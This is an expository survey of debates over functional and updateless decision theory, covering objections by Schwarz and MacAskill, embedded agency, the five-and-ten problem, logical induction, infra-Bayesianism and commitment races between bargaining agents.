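These cases differ in how much they depend on other agents. The blackmailer has goals and would make the threat only if it was likely to profit her. The predictors in Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging need no goals, and AlephNeil called such figures "telepathic robots". They only make one part of the world depend on what the agent would do in another. For the absent-minded driver, the agent's own forgetfulness creates that dependence. LessWrong's page on the *absent minded driver dilemma* describes the agent's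 problem as "strictly of its own making". So the reason for choosing policies does not always come from other people, although most of the disputed cases include someone who predicts the agent.

### A useful disposition or a rational act?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He agreed that it can be useful to be someone who refuses blackmail, but denied that this makes refusing rational. Suppose a person can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer, and knows she will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. Under FDT, she should refuse because people who refuse seldom receive threats, but she has already received this one and can no longer avoid it.

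FDT advises refusing only if the blackmailer is reliable enough. Suppose she misjudges one person in a thousand. She then threatens nearly everyone who would pay, and each of them loses $1. She also threatens one in a thousand of those who would refuse, and they are ruined. Refusing is the better policy only if ruin is no worse than losing $999. The worse the ruin is, the more reliable she has to be, and Schwarz stipulates that she is extremely reliable.

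Schwarz did not claim that his judgement about the case settles the matter, because neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. He mainly argued against the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who have already received the threat, those who follow CDT do better, although those who follow FDT may do better over their whole lives because they receive fewer threats. An engineer can use the whole-life comparison to decide what kind of agent to build, but Schwarz did not think it settles what the agent should do. Even the engineer's answer depends on the environment, since someone might reward CDT agents and punish FDT agents. A reader replied that no decision theory could protect its followers from someone who punished them for following it, so this should not count against FDT in particular.

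Schwarz also pointed out that an engineer could get the same benefits by changing what the agent wants. Under CDT, a proud person who would rather see the blackmailer exposed than submit will refuse to pay, and a prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will cooperate. These agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that such problems practically never arise in our world. Differences in what people want would then explain much of the success of those who keep promises and resist threats, with no need for a new decision theory. This explanation doesn't settle what an agent with purely selfish goals should do.

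In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children, and his life is much worse than it would be under CDT. The same reader objected that the story cannot be consistent if every ancestor reasoned identically and without error, because the chain has to begin with somebody. Schwarz answered that he meant the link between father and son to be reliable but imperfect, so no contradiction arises.

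Defenders of FDT also questioned whether the person facing the threat can be sure that she is real. If the blackmailer predicts people by imagining or simulating them, she might be part of the prediction, and her refusal to pay would then prevent the real threat. Schwarz replied that he is certain he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The defence is stronger when the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation than when he relies on gossip or his judgement of character.

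Schwarz also objected to the theory's foundations. To evaluate an act, an FDT agent supposes that a mathematical function returns a particular output, which may not be its actual output. But anything follows from a false mathematical claim, including both that the second box holds a million and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no full account of such suppositions. Schwarz wondered why they had not used an ordinary supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which could be true or false without contradicting mathematics.

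### The Bomb

In a 2019 LessWrong critique, the philosopher William MacAskill described what many readers consider the hardest case for FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if they take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She left a note saying she had predicted the agent would take the right box. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

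FDT recommends the left box. An agent whose policy is to take the right box pays $100 almost every time, while one whose policy is to take the left box pays nothing and has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of finding the bomb there. The left-box policy has the higher expected utility unless burning to death is worse than losing about $10²⁶. But the agent can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks taking the left box is then plainly irrational. He appeals to the principle that someone who is certain of the result of each option should choose the one with the best result.

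Supporters of FDT reply that the case looks decisive only because it starts with the one agent in a trillion trillion for whom the prediction failed. Anyone choosing a policy beforehand would accept so small a risk to save $100, and people accept larger risks whenever they cross a road. MacAskill can accept this argument because it shows that the disposition is good, which he does not dispute, and the agent facing the bomb already knows that the prediction failed for her. In his original case, the predictor simulated the agent, so a defender can say that the agent might be the simulation. Later versions do not specify the predictor's method, and FDT gives the same advice as long as the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure.

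MacAskill also argued that it is unclear when two things run the same procedure. He imagined a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign in front of every positive answer and omits it from every negative one. Examining its circuits would not tell us whether it computes a different function or the same function for people who read the minus sign differently. If there is no fact about which procedure a predictor is running, there may be no fact about what FDT recommends. A related worry concerns predictors who rely on crude signs. If a predictor forecasts one-boxing from the agent's nationality, her forecast does not depend on the agent's procedure, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. If we gradually improve her method until she fully simulates the agent, FDT's advice has to switch at some point, although her accuracy may hardly change.

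MacAskill's alternative was to apply CDT to characters, rules and decision procedures as well as acts, asking which of each has the best effects. It may be best to become an agent who would take the left box, even though taking it would be wrong. This extends the causal theorists' concession about Newcomb's problem, and it gives the agent two verdicts that she cannot always follow together.

Several philosophers have tried to reconcile the two verdicts. Schwarz noted that FDT resembles earlier proposals by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher, who judged choices by the dispositions behind them. Under Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010), an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do. Its verdict on counterfactual mugging matches UDT's, and it also implies that the costly act is rational.

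A more recent proposal keeps FDT's recommendations but stops calling it a decision theory. Decision theory would cover which act is rational, and a separate theory of commitment would cover what a person should bind herself to in advance. Everyone agrees that binding oneself can be beneficial, so the proposal is to make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A person who has made this commitment refuses the blackmailer and pays the driver out of loyalty to her earlier self, and she can admit that these acts are irrational by the ordinary standard.

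This removes much of what critics find absurd in FDT, because nobody has to call burning rational. It also makes the advice depend on psychology, since the commitment works only if it really changes what the person will do, and a predictor who examined her before she made it will have seen someone who gives in. In counterfactual mugging, the proposal needs an unusually strong kind of commitment. An agent who makes the general commitment only after the predictor has tossed the coin and made its forecast can no longer gain anything by paying the $100, yet the commitment still requires her to pay if she would have agreed to it before the toss.

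## 2016 to 2023: reasoning about calculations not yet done

UDT and FDT both require an agent to consider outputs that its program will not return, which means supposing mathematical falsehoods. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that any agent that is part of the world it reasons about faces this difficulty, even if it is the only agent there. Their argument is probably the best reason to think that the hard problems of decision theory come from limited cognition.

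"Embedded Agency" compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which turns his button presses into pictures on a screen. He can hold the whole game in his head, so he can work out what each possible button press would produce and pick the best. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to influence, and her choice is itself a fact about that world. Since she will make only one choice, it is unclear what it means to ask what would result from the others. She is also smaller than the world, so she cannot hold an accurate model of it, and the world can contain copies of her and people who predict her.

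Most theories of rational choice describe someone like Alexei. They start from a table that gives the result of each act in each state, and assume that somebody outside the problem has filled it in. The same is true of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI, so it never appears in the worlds it considers.

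### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. There is no predictor, copy of the agent or opponent. The agent is a program, A, and the world is another program that pays A the value of the bill it takes. A has the source code of both. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to a larger sum than taking the $10. If it finds one in the time allowed, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

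Demski and Garrabrant show that A takes the $5 if it searches long enough, though one would expect it to take the $10. Let P be the statement "if A takes the $5 it gets $5, and if A takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. A finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
2. A then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A does not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first part is true whatever the second part is, so the second half of P is also true.
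4. So if P is provable, P is true. A's proof system can establish this from the text of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate, P is provable. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. P is true only because A acts on it. A has made no error of logic, so it can't discover its mistake by thinking for longer.

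The example looks rigged, since a proof can only ever lead A to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant concede this and consider a fairer program, which searches for proofs about what each act leads to, starting with the shortest, and then takes the better act. In this simple world it takes the $10, because the sensible proof is very short. But if someone rewrites the world's program to be harder to analyse but pay the same amounts, the sensible proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

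Another suggestion is that a real agent is never quite certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. This avoids the division by zero that arises when an agent conditions on an act it is sure not to take, but it can produce strange expectations. Suppose an agent turns right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, because it would be malfunctioning in other ways too. It may then keep turning left for that reason alone, without having learned anything about the road on the right.

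The agent could also make itself occasionally try each act at random. If it faced the five-and-ten problem many times, it would sometimes take the $10, get $10 and correct its beliefs. This works in many cases, as long as the agent cannot tell when it is about to experiment. In a version of the argument on MIRI's website, Demski and Garrabrant give an example where it fails. A woman applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If she steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee it, and she may profit from the theft. If she stole routinely, the interviewer would foresee it and not hire her. She would therefore be wrong to conclude from profitable random thefts that stealing deliberately would also be profitable.

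The security guard's problem needs an interviewer, and Demski and Garrabrant observe that cases where experimenting misleads the agent seem to involve something that resembles or models the agent. The original problem needs nobody else, so it passes the solitude check. That makes it better evidence for the cognition answer than the smoking lesion, where critics can dispute whether EDT and CDT disagree. However, A takes the $5 because it searched for long enough, not because it lacked computing power. "Limited cognition" therefore covers this case only if it includes the difficulty of reasoning about oneself.

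### Prices for logical statements

An agent that has not yet worked out what it will do is uncertain about the output of a calculation. Hacking's rules permit this uncertainty but don't determine which probabilities the agent should have until it finishes. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed an answer based on a market.

"Logical Induction" describes a market in which every sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. A separate process slowly publishes theorems. Traders are strategies for buying and selling shares in response to the prices so far. A trader is efficiently computable if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if, across the outcomes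 that the published theorems leave open, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices.

Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing sentences of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 6 cents, although one digit in ten is a 7. A trader who buys these shares gains an average of 4 cents on each for as long as the mistake lasts. This strategy takes little computation, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually approach 10 cents, provided no efficient method predicts the digits better. Other traders can profit without knowing what a sentence is about. If shares in a sentence and its negation together cost less than $1, a trader can buy both, because one of them must pay $1.

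Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from the same definition. A logical inductor learns patterns among theorems before they are proved. If a program only produces numbers in a certain range, the inductor's probabilities come to reflect this without anyone running the program each time. In the limit, these probabilities obey the ordinary rules of probability.

A logical inductor can also assign sensible probabilities to sentences about itself. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and worth buying. Otherwise it is false and worth selling, so no price seems stable. The definition of a logical inductor avoids this problem by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. A trader who buys at a low price and sells at a high one must then do neither at some price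 in between, and the market can settle there.

These guarantees apply only in the long run. The definition allows any finite number of bad prices, so the buyer of the pi ticket can meet it without giving the millionth digit a 10% chance of being a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that meets the definition, but they call its running time "abysmal" and say that no calculation can establish how quickly its prices improve. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and doesn't estimate how much computation particular tasks need. A logical inductor also cannot concentrate on the sentences that matter for a decision.

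Even with good probabilities, the agent needs a rule for using them. An obvious rule is to compare the expected payoff given that it takes the $5 with that given that it takes the $10, and choose the higher. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) showed that an agent that follows this rule need not learn to take the $10. In the market, a belief about what happens if the agent takes the $10 corresponds to a bet that lapses if it doesn't. Suppose the prices start out implying that taking the $10 pays nothing. The agent takes the $5, and all bets about the $10 lapse. Traders who correctly bet that taking the $10 pays $10 make no profit, so the prices do not have to change.

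A reader replied that the problem may come from the approximation, because it does not arise for an agent that can consult an oracle. Such an agent can ask whether any act provably leads to $10 before it considers smaller sums. It finds that taking the $10 does, so it takes the $10. With enough computing power and the right design, then, the free-computation check supports the cognition answer, although no computer could have that much power.

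### Supposing something false

If an agent's program returns "$5", then "if it returned $10, the agent would get $10" is a logical counterfactual. Mathematicians make claims of this kind without much trouble. In 1993, they could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves with a certain unusual property. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, they can also validly say that if it were false, 1 would equal 2. The first claim seems better, but nobody has found a general rule that allows claims like it and excludes those like the second.

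Treating logical counterfactuals as ordinary "if" statements to prove leads to spurious proofs, and treating them as conditional probabilities leads to division by zero. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) raises the second problem for versions of UDT that condition on the agent's program choosing a policy it does not in fact choose.

FDT avoids both problems by intervening on the procedure's output in a causal model. But the model must already specify what depends on that output, which is what the agent wanted to find out. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", noting that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. This comparison offers limited reassurance, because the mathematicians do not know whether the conjecture is false, while an agent may be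 able to prove what it will do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* is more doubtful about whether a satisfactory method exists.

One could instead use the beliefs an agent had before it settled the question. A logical inductor that has not yet seen a proof of Fermat's last theorem must have prices that allow for the theorem being false. Those prices are probably reasonable, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not prove this. Chris Leong proposed that the agent disregard enough of what it knows about itself that every act becomes possible again, but had not made this precise in 2019. In the approach of Meulemans and colleagues, an untaken act would indicate a different universe. This keeps the mathematics consistent, but someone still has to choose which universe.

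The unsolved problem of how one agent should reason about logical counterfactuals also affects cooperation between agents. *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019) observes that some versions of these theories work only if everyone knows that everyone else uses a sufficiently similar algorithm. If the rule for logical counterfactuals contains arbitrary details, different agents might fill them in differently and fail to cooperate.

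### Paying over a digit of pi

An agent who follows UDT pays in counterfactual mugging because paying was the better policy before the coin toss. In a variant, the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided it expects that she would have paid $100 had the digit been even. She works out that the digit is even, and the predictor asks her for $100.

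Before the coin landed, anyone would have given each side a 50% chance. But the digit was always even, and it "could have been odd" only in the sense that the agent hadn't yet calculated it. To apply updateless decision theory (UDT) to the digit, she has to decide which earlier state of ignorance to reason from.

If she gives "odd" a probability of q, the policy of paying is worth

$10,000q − $100(1 − q),

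which is positive when q is above about 1%. Before she calculates anything, q is 50% and she should pay. Suppose she does the calculation once, and her calculations give the wrong answer 2% of the time. Paying is still worth $102 on average. If checking the result reduces the chance of error to 0.5%, paying loses about $50. Her decision therefore depends on whether she fixes her policy before or after the check, and nothing in the problem says which is right.

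She could go back to her earliest self, but that self knew little mathematics and may never have heard of pi. If the predictor had used the second decimal digit, which is 4, many adults could not remember a time when they knew what pi was but were unsure of that digit. More generally, according to MIRI's account of UDT, an earlier self can choose a policy for every situation only if it can foresee them all, and real agents keep thinking of new possibilities.

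In a discussion below Finnveden's post, Demski described the resulting trade-off. Suppose that on day n an agent follows the policy it would have chosen with what it knew on an earlier day, f(n). If f(n) is log₂ n, then on day 1,000,000 the agent relies on what it knew on day 20. A function that grows more slowly keeps the agent ignorant of more calculations, so it pays in more games of this kind. But the agent then relies for longer on poor early judgement about everything else. Beyond some point, choosing a slower function only makes the agent do worse.

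This puzzle depends on both another agent and limited cognition. Without a predictor, nobody would reward the agent for what she would have done. If she had known every digit from the start, she could not have evaluated her policy from an earlier state of ignorance, and she would refuse even under UDT.

### Testing advice by its results

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, try to do without logical counterfactuals. Their agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then observes only the reward for the option it picked. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

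- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent keeps testing it by doing what it recommends. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if, in those tests, the total shortfall between rewards and promises grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a distant binary digit of pi. One hypothesis recommends the certain option and promises 0.6. That option always gives 0.6, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times. After the last rejection, the agent's estimates are at least 0.6, and by the first condition its rewards must average at least 0.6. If it cannot predict the digits, betting on them averages only 0.5, so it has to take the certain option nearly every time. If the certain option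 gave 0.4, a hypothesis that recommended the digits and promised 0.49 would earn more than that on average, and the agent would learn to bet on the digits.

The same reasoning applies to a repeated five-and-ten problem. A hypothesis that recommends taking the $10 and predicts a reward of $10 is always right, so the agent must eventually earn $10 on average. In Garrabrant's market, the belief that taking the $10 would pay nothing could persist by keeping the agent from taking it. Here it can't, because the second condition forces the agent to test the recommendation with the higher predicted reward.

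Oesterheld and colleagues also discuss a choice that defeats any logically omniscient agent. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program takes the first option, and otherwise 0. An omniscient agent knows which option it will take, so it knows that the other is better. Their own agent learns to take the 0.5, because the second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, and the theory does not consider what it would have paid otherwise. For a similar reason, the agent learns to take one box in repeated versions of Newcomb's problem, and its choices generally agree with EDT.

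They show how to build such an agent using an auction in which hypotheses bid for control of each choice. The winner pays the reward it promised and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances that add up without limit, so it can eventually afford another test. The agent needs only slightly more computation than its hypotheses do.

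When two of these agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, they can learn to cooperate even though each cares only about the current round. An agent may have a hypothesis that defecting earns 5 points. If its partner also defects whenever the agent tests this, the agent gets only 1 point each time and can go on rejecting the hypothesis. But the two conditions don't require the tests to coincide. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that suitable pairs of agents can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both more than 1 point on average, the amount each can guarantee alone. For example, one agent could always cooperate while the other cooperated in three rounds out of ten, for averages of 1.2 and 4.7 points respectively. The theory removes the contradictions that omniscience creates in games, but it still allows too many equilibria, as Tennenholtz's programs do.

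It also gives no guidance to someone who has to choose only once. The agent learns to treat distant digits as even bets, but it doesn't have to do so at the start. Oesterheld and colleagues think no theory could determine in practice what odds people should accept on an unproved conjecture.

### Learning a model and deciding within it

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher associated with MIRI, raised a broader objection in a 2019 comment on Finnveden's post. In most work on decision theory, the agent receives a finished model of its problem, such as a causal diagram, and researchers disagree about what it should do next. Kosoy thinks it is a mistake to separate learning a model from deciding how to act on it. In her view, a type of model makes sense only together with a method for learning models of that type. An agent in Newcomb's problem, for example, must somehow have learned that the predictor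 is reliable.

If an agent learns about the predictor in Newcomb's problem by playing many times, any standard learning algorithm will end up taking one box, because that earns more money. The agent comes to believe that taking one box causes the million to appear. This belief is physically false but consistent with everything the agent observes. In counterfactual mugging, it is hard to see how experience could teach an agent that the predictor responds to what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. The agent could learn this if it could make commitments and watch the results, but Kosoy was not convinced that a good agent has to handle such cases.

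Demski agreed that learning and deciding belong together but thought the account was incomplete. An agent that expects to meet only one more predictor has no future rounds to protect, so it tends to take both boxes. A predictor that has studied the agent's program can foresee this and leave the opaque box empty. An agent that predictably took one box would do better in that same round. Kosoy replied by asking how the agent could know that the predictor would be right the first time. If it knew from meeting many other predictors, it would have learned to take one box after all. Leong objected more simply that a model can be useful even if its assumptions are false. People use calculus to find the volume of a sphere without believing that space is infinitely divisible.

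Kosoy developed her alternative, infra-Bayesianism, with Alex Appel. It starts from the fact that the world is too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe fully. As she explained on AXRP, an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything that might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis about an endless sequence of binary digits could be that every second digit is 0, with no constraint on the others. The agent has a prior over such hypotheses and, within each one, values a policy by its worst expected result. If a hypothesis puts the chance of rain between 30% and 45%, a ticket that pays $10 if it rains is worth $3, and one that pays $10 if it stays dry is worth $5.50.

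Kosoy regards problems with predictors as a special case of this. An agent cannot fully predict something that is predicting it, so its hypotheses cannot describe the predictor in detail. For Newcomb's problem, the agent uses a hypothesis that leaves the forecast open and assigns infinite utility to any outcome in which the forecast is wrong. No observation contradicts this hypothesis, because the agent never sees a wrong forecast. The infinite utility means that a wrong forecast is never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the forecast will be right. The worst result of taking one box is then $1,000,000 and the worst result of taking both is $1,000, so the agent takes one. In a later version, Kosoy and Appel replaced the infinite utility with a formal way of stating that a wrong forecast is impossible.

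The method fails when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor supplies the million only if he expects the agent to take just one box when she sees the money. If he wrongly expects her to take both, he leaves the box empty, so she never faces the choice that would show his error. Kosoy says one could treat this as a limit on which problems are fair. The method does handle counterfactual mugging with a coin, because heads and tails both have a real chance of occurring. A version that uses a digit of pi the agent has already calculated seems not to count as fair under this limit.

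If Kosoy is right, many of the puzzles about predictors come from the agent's inability to model a world larger than itself, which strongly supports the view that decision theory is mainly about limited cognition. Her theory is less useful for understanding cooperation. In 2019 she said cooperation between similar agents was the one class of problems she was really unsure how to handle, and on AXRP she said the theory of games between infra-Bayesian agents still needed to be developed. Planning for the worst case works well when one player's gain is the other's loss, but it does not give two players a reason to trust each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

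### Consistency against learning

Cole Wyeth argued in 2025, in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, that UDT takes the good principle of consistency too far. The usual arguments for Bayesian probability are that an agent's beliefs should be consistent with each other and should change in ways consistent with its earlier beliefs. But a consistent agent can be badly wrong if it starts from a bad prior. Ordinary Bayesians hope that evidence will eventually correct their mistakes, whereas an updateless agent never revises its prior.

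The danger is greater when the prior also covers mathematics. Suppose an agent initially thought there was a 2% chance that 7 × 8 is 54. A predictor now asks for $100 and explains that he would have paid $10,000 if 7 × 8 had been 54 and he had expected the agent to pay in the actual case. Under the agent's initial beliefs, paying is worth $102 by the earlier formula. The agent now knows that 7 × 8 could never have been 54, but if it still acts on its initial beliefs, it will pay every time someone makes this offer. Wyeth objects that an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

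Wyeth spent a week asking researchers how far back an updateless agent should go and found no agreement. On the most demanding view, it should honour commitments it would have made before it existed, when it knew nothing about the universe. A more modest view starts from when it first knew some basic facts, but then it could make all its commitments at that time and would not need UDT. Wyeth thinks it doesn't do so because no agent can think through every possible commitment at once, and so suggests that UDT is "(secretly?) about computational boundedness".

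Wyeth prefers instead to apply EDT to the choice of a policy. The agent uses all its current knowledge, including mathematics, and commits to a policy when it sees value in doing so. It should then do well against any predictor it had time to anticipate. It would not pay in the 7 × 8 case if it had learned the answer before committing. However, an agent that can freely modify itself might start making permanent commitments as soon as it exists, when it knows almost nothing, and so repeat the mistake Wyeth finds in UDT. Wyeth calls the scheme "highly heuristic and ramshackle", and hopes that an agent would need to do a lot of mathematics before seeing any reason to commit itself.

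Demski had defended the updateless approach against a similar worry in 2019. He conceded that it works less well for logical uncertainty than for uncertainty about coin flips, where the prior has a clear meaning, but did not think this was a reason to abandon it. Wyeth also allows that someone might find a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent knows enough to judge them, though no one has yet said what that prior would be.

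## 2019 to 2024: when learning more weakens a bargaining position

An agent's limits can also matter because another agent knows about them, and the agent with fewer limits may then do worse. The usual example is "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem that the computer scientist Gary Drescher described.

The predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent. He knows only that it follows UDT and that its computer is powerful enough to simulate him. The agent runs the simulation and learns his forecast. It then treats the contents of the large box as fixed, so it takes both boxes to get an extra $1,000. The predictor can foresee this from what he knows about the agent, so he leaves the large box empty and the agent gets only $1,000. The same program on a slower computer could not have worked out the forecast. It would have treated the forecast as depending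 on its own output, taken one box and received $1,000,000.

In principle, the agent could learn the forecast and then disregard it. But the versions of UDT that researchers had written down compare acts by searching for proofs of what each leads to, and have no rule for disregarding a proof. The agent could also decide not to run the simulation. Either way, it has to decide how to use the forecast before learning it, when it has done little of its thinking.

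A formal model that builds on work by Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to LessWrong, shows that speed is only part of the explanation. The agent and the predictor both search for proofs, but one has stronger axioms, which can prove that the other's system proves only true statements. If the agent has the stronger axioms, it can prove that the forecast will be right, so it takes one box and finds the million. If the predictor has them and the agent has the longer search, the agent can reproduce the predictor's calculation but cannot prove that it is reliable, so the agent takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. One could argue that taking both is the right choice for an agent without that proof.

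In 2011, Slepnev also devised a bargaining game that shows the same weakness, and *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* starts from that game. A human and an agent that can simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, both receive what they wrote, and otherwise they receive nothing. If the agent finds out by simulation that the human will write 9, its best reply is 1. A human who understands this writes 9 and gets nearly everything. She cannot simulate the agent, but she only needs to know that it will find out her number and choose its best reply.

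### Commitment races

The game of Chicken shows what happens when both sides understand this advantage. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are these:

| | Other player swerves | Other player goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If one driver visibly throws away her steering wheel, the other does best to swerve, so she gets 4 and he gets 1. Each driver therefore wants to commit first.

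Now suppose neither driver can see what the other has done. A driver who thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will swerve values going straight at 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6 and swerving at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so she commits to going straight. If the other driver starts from the same prior, he does too, and they crash. Neither has miscalculated, since going straight is the better choice for anyone who thinks the other is more than 50% likely to swerve.

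Daniel Kokotajlo named the problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considered agents who look only at the consequences of their acts and ignore how their options came about, and he called them both bullies and cowards. They make a threat whenever they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to a threat whenever resisting would be worse for them. Each therefore gains by committing before the other does, although both would be better off if they learned about each other first.

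In these races, "first" depends on whether an agent has already learned of the other's commitment when it makes its own, not on clock time. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives an example in which a commitment seems to come too late even though nobody has made a threat yet. A researcher has obtained the original program of a wealthy artificial agent that follows CDT. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Before he decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it could never pay. But he bases his forecast on the original program, which the agent can no longer affect, so CDT gives it no reason to rewrite itself. The researcher can tell this from the program, so he releases the virus and the agent pays.

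An agent that follows UDT avoids this because it treats the researcher's forecast and its own act as depending on the same decision procedure. If that procedure leads the agent to refuse to pay, the researcher will have foreseen the refusal and will not release the virus. Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Agents who expect others to learn of their commitments and adapt to them therefore have a reason to become updateless as early as possible, when they know very little.

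Early commitments can lead to disaster even between agents who only want to be treated fairly. Kokotajlo imagines two agents that each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. Suppose they are dividing 100 hours on a telescope, and the first has work for only 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which here gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both the same fraction of the most they could have used. The first could have used 50 hours and the second 100, so they get about 33 and 67. If the first agent has committed to the Nash solution and the second to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they demand 117 hours between them. Each considers the other's demand unfair, so their commitments require them to punish each other.

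One objection is that an intelligent agent would see this coming and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to be first pushes agents to commit before they have thought enough to foresee the problem. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas a program might do it by altering its own code. Kokotajlo himself once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't commit himself to anything. He was not certain that the problem is serious. The incentive to bully also depends on the other agents, since threatening those who retaliate on principle leads mainly to fights.

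### Deciding earlier than everyone else

UDT does well in Chicken against an opponent who waits to see its move. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski argued that this advantage disappears when both players are updateless. He called the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision", because each player wants to fix its policy before the other does. Each also wants to understand how the other will respond to that policy, but neither can see the other's decision first, so they are in effect trying to coordinate while choosing at the same time.

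In Chicken, choosing a policy early can repeat the original game. Suppose each driver can either commit to going straight or wait, and if both wait, they will agree to swerve and get 3 each. If only one commits, he gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both commit, they crash. These are the payoffs of Chicken, with "commit" in place of "go straight" and "wait" in place of "swerve", so the drivers face the same conflict at an earlier time.

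Demski adds that the earlier decision is harder. The earlier an agent decides, the more options it has and the less time it has to compare them. A driver who only picks an act has two options. A driver who picks a rule for responding to the other driver's act has 2² = 4, because the rule must give a reply to each of two acts. There are 2⁴ = 16 rules for responding to the other driver's choice among those four, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 for responding to a choice among those 16.

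In game theory, many explanations of how players reach an equilibrium involve repetition, either in real games or in the players' imaginations. Demski thinks that cooperation by proof also involves repetition. One way to calculate what programs such as FairBot will do is to work in rounds, counting a statement as proved in each round if it held in every earlier one. The first round has no earlier rounds, so "the other program cooperates" counts as proved and FairBot cooperates. In this calculation, FairBot keeps cooperating until the other program defects and then never cooperates again, which is a well-known strategy for repeated games called Grim Trigger.

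If agents have to learn how to reason about each other, an agent that refuses to learn is at a disadvantage. But learning does not guarantee a good result, because repeated games have many equilibria and some are very bad. Demski also doubts that updateless agents can coordinate by each going back to a state of ignorance. One agent can cooperate with its own later selves this way because they all share a prior. But different agents' priors tend to agree because the agents have learned about the same world, and they would have to set that knowledge aside.

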